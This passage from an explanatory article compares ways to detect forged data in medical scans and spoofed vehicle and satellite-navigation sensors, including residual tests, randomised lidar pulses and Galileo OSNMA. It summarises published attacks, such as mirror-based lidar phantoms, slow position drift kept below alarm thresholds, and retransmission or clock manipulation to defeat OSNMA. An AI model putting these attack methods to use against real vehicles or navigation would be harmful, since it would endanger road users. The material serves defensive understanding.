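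Repeating every clear scan would do more harm than good. Finding one forgery among 100,000 scans would take 100,000 repeats, and at 6 mSv each the patients would receive 600 sieverts in total. Radiation protection commonly uses a rule of thumb of a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, which is uncertain at such low doses but would imply about 30 deaths. It makes more sense to compare stored files with separate copies, which involves no radiation, and to repeat scans when a clear result doesn't fit the patient's symptoms or before irreversible treatment.

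### Matching a scan to the patient's body

Earlier scans can also show whether a new one comes from the right person. Ueda and colleagues trained a network to compare scout images, the low-dose overviews that a CT scanner takes before the main scan. For each of 1,291 follow-up images, they used it to search for the same person among earlier images of 4,808 patients. The best match was correct 90.7% of the time. Accuracy was higher when both scanners came from the same manufacturer (92.9%) than when they didn't (85.9%).

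A hospital would usually have an easier task, because it would only need to check whether a scan matches the one patient named in its header. Its error rate might therefore be lower than 9%, but it would still have to decide how much similarity counts as a match. *Patient Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning for Preventing Human Errors* proposes the same kind of check for chest X-rays.

Such a check could catch a misfiled scan, another person's X-ray in an insurance claim, or a scan of a computer-generated body. It would almost certainly miss a single added or erased nodule, because the ribs, spine and heart would still be the patient's own.

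Photographing patients during portable X-rays provides a different check on identity, but it isn't fully independent either. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* describes a system in which a separate camera takes the picture and a server matches it to an X-ray by time and machine. The server then labels the picture using the X-ray's header, so a wrong name could end up on both. To catch the error, the radiologist would have to notice that the person in the picture doesn't fit the X-ray or the earlier pictures.

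### Comparing a vehicle's sensors

Vehicles can make such comparisons many times a second. Radar measures distance with radio waves, a camera records visible light, and inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without any signal from the surroundings. A false laser echo appears only in the lidar data.

Yahia and colleagues used mirrors to make a vehicle's lidar register a phantom car and to hide a traffic cone from it, and they checked both places with a thermal camera. The place where the phantom car registered was no warmer or cooler than its surroundings. The mirror hiding the cone appeared as a cool rectangle against the warmer road. The team warns that hot weather can remove the contrast, that thermal cameras have low resolution, and that rain or dirt can cover the lens.

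Combining the sensors' readings is not enough to expose a false one. Software typically weights each sensor in proportion to 1/error², so the sensor with the smaller expected error counts for more. Suppose lidar usually locates a vehicle to within 0.05 metres and a second method to within 0.2 metres. The weights are 400 and 25, so lidar counts for 94% of the result. A false shift of 1 metre in the lidar position then moves the combined position by 0.94 metres, even though the second method's position conflicts with the lidar's.

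Attackers can make one false input override accurate ones. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe one attack that manipulates only lidar but makes it dominate the combined result, and another that spoofs satellite signals when they can override better sensors. In *ATLAS*, even LoGoNet, which also had unaltered camera images, missed every target vehicle in the 20-degree removal attack.

Sensors can also fail together. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite an object designed to mislead both a camera and a lidar at once. Some systems use satellite positions to correct lidar scans for the vehicle's own movement, so a false satellite signal can distort the lidar data too. Adding a second identical motion sensor gives little extra protection against sound, because the same pitch shakes both. Some drone controllers therefore carry several motion sensors that resonate at different pitches.

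### The residual test

A residual is the difference between a measurement and the value that software predicted from other evidence. A residual test raises an alarm when this difference is too large:

alarm if |measurement − prediction| > threshold

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and its lidar scans ten times a second. Based on the wheel and inertial sensor readings, the car should move 1.5 metres between scans. If matching the lidar scans gives 2.3 metres, the residual is 0.8 metres, which exceeds a threshold of 0.3 metres and triggers an alarm.

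The threshold is hard to choose. If ordinary errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, a threshold of 0.3 metres flags about 0.27% of authentic measurements. At 36,000 scans an hour, that is almost 100 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold to 0.5 metres reduces them to about one every 48 hours of driving, but it also lets an attacker shift each measurement further without being detected.

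A patient attacker can stay below either threshold. An extra 2 centimetres per scan would look like ordinary error, but after ten seconds the position would be wrong by 2 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that satellite spoofers often start with small errors and increase them to get past the filters that combine sensor readings. Software can catch such a drift by adding up residuals over a longer period, but an inertial sensor's small errors also add up, so a longer period needs a higher threshold.

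### An inertial defence against moving false walls

Nagata and colleagues developed a residual test called ISD-SLAM against their own D-SLAMSpoof attack, in which false walls move towards and away from a vehicle. It compares the movement that scan matching gives with dead reckoning, an estimate of position from speed and direction alone. The inertial sensors and wheels supply that estimate, and the laser doesn't affect them. The test combines two differences into one score:

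D = w₁ × (difference in direction) + w₂ × (difference in speed)

When D exceeds the threshold, the vehicle discards the lidar position and continues by dead reckoning. After the attack, the software restarts scan matching and joins the new track to the old one.

The team chose the weights and threshold on one course and tested them on others. In both test sequences, 96% of alarms were correct (precision) and the method caught 97% of attacks (recall). Switching to dead reckoning stopped the position error from growing sharply.

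These are good results, but all the attacks on the defended system were simulated. The team's indoor experiment with a real laser tested the attack but not the defense. If half the test moments were under attack, the reported figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 4%. At that rate, nearly every alarm on a normal road would be false, because attacks there are rare. Nagata and colleagues say that choosing the weights for an unknown route remains difficult.

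The defence also assumes that the attacker has only a laser. Someone who could also disturb the inertial sensors would be attacking both of the measurements being compared. Dead reckoning becomes less accurate over time, so it is suited only to short attacks.

### Challenge and response

A sensor that sends out its own signal can test whether an echo came from that signal. It varies the signal unpredictably (the challenge) and accepts only echoes that match (the response).

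If an attacker times false pulses to make a wall appear 15 metres from a lidar, the lidar can scatter the false points by delaying each of its own pulses by a random amount. Delays of up to 200 nanoseconds spread the points across a range of 30 metres, because each nanosecond changes the calculated distance by 0.15 metres. Software can remove these scattered points more easily than a wall.

A lidar can also give each pulse a pattern and reject echoes that lack it. If the lidar chose each pattern at random from 256, an attacker who guessed would match about four of every 1,000 pulses. Radar can similarly vary how its frequency changes.

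Nagata and colleagues consider randomised pulses an effective defence against injected points. However, the pulses don't stop every removal attack, nor do they stop attacks with mirrors, because mirrors return the lidar's own light.

The same idea could help an online doctor who receives a photograph of a rash. On a video call, the doctor could ask the patient to wipe the skin with a wet cloth. A patient who had painted on the rash for the photograph might not have prepared for that request.

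### Signed satellite messages

Navigation satellites can't respond to a challenge from each receiver, because they only broadcast. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, instead uses a delay. Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) works in three steps of 30 seconds each:

1. The satellite sends its navigation message, which includes its orbit and the time.
2. It sends a tag, a short code calculated from the message with a secret key.
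3. It reveals the key. The receiver recalculates the tag and accepts the message if the two match.

A forger can't calculate the tag in time because the key is still secret. *OSNMA definition, status and future developments* (Simon, 2026) gives the tag length as 40 bits, so a single guess has about a one in a trillion chance of being correct.

The receiver can confirm that a key is genuine because each key is the hash of the one that Galileo will reveal next:

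K₁ = hash(K₂), K₂ = hash(K₃), and so on

A hash is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. A receiver can therefore trace a new key back through earlier ones to a digitally signed first key, but nobody can use the published keys to calculate the next one.

OSNMA, Galileo's message authentication service, became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph (a device that records driving time) with OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). The service lets a receiver identify messages that have not passed authentication, but the centre says it doesn't prevent spoofing or protect against jamming. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that receivers with OSNMA distinguished Galileo's messages from modified ones in outdoor trials in Norway.

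### Genuine signals at the wrong time

A receiver calculates its position from the content of satellite messages and their arrival times, but OSNMA authenticates only the content. Delaying one satellite's signal by a microsecond makes that satellite seem 300 metres further away. In *Cryptography Is Not Enough*, Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022) received satellite signals and retransmitted them with a different delay for each satellite. They moved a receiver's calculated position by almost 4,000 kilometres without changing any message. Processing and forwarding took less than 24 milliseconds, far less than the time a receiver waits for the key it needs to authenticate a message.

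The receivers in that experiment didn't check authentication, so the test doesn't directly show that OSNMA receivers fail. But the messages were unaltered, so an authentication check would have detected nothing wrong. The team also assumed that the receiver had no other defence, such as examining the physical signal. A vehicle that compared its satellite position with measurements from its wheels would immediately detect a jump of 4,000 kilometres.

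OSNMA also depends on the receiver's own clock. Once Galileo has revealed a key, anyone can use it to make valid tags for past times. Receivers therefore reject messages whose time differs too much from their clock, typically by more than about 30 seconds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, falsified the clock and the satellite signal together, so the two agreed and the check passed. The attacks succeeded against two commercial and two software receivers that use OSNMA. They required a way to change the receiver's clock, for instance through an unprotected time source, so a clock that outsiders can't set would block them.

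Galileo is preparing a second service that protects the arrival times by encrypting part of the ranging signal. On 16 September 2026, five satellites broadcast this signal over Europe for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated their positions from it, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*. Validation is due in 2027, before the service becomes operational. Encryption should make it harder to separate the satellites' signals and delay them individually, but it may not stop someone from rebroadcasting all of them together, since the copy would contain the genuine encrypted signal.

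A cruder attack is to block the authentication. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reports a Finnish finding that strong jamming can overcome and degrade OSNMA. The receiver must then do without a satellite position or accept one it can't authenticate, much as a hospital must decide whether to use an unsigned scan.

### Acting on a disagreement

When two sensors disagree, a vehicle still has to decide whether to brake. At night, a camera may miss a real obstacle that the lidar detects, so a rule that discarded every object the camera missed would eventually cause a collision. Yahia and colleagues suggest lowering confidence in the suspect object, or slowing down until later measurements show whether it is real.

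Lowering the system's confidence in a false obstacle may not prevent a needless stop. If hitting an obstacle is 50 times as bad as braking for nothing, the vehicle should brake whenever the probability of a real obstacle exceeds about 2%. It therefore still brakes if camera data reduces that probability from 70% to 5%. An attacker who only wants to stop traffic can succeed even when the system rates the phantom obstacle as probably false.

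Slowing down early is a good compromise because it has little downside and gives the sensors more time. Doctors can often allow more time for checks too. A woman waiting weeks for a biopsy loses almost nothing if the hospital repeats her CT that morning. The man with the suspected stroke is an exception because his doctors may not have time for a second scan.
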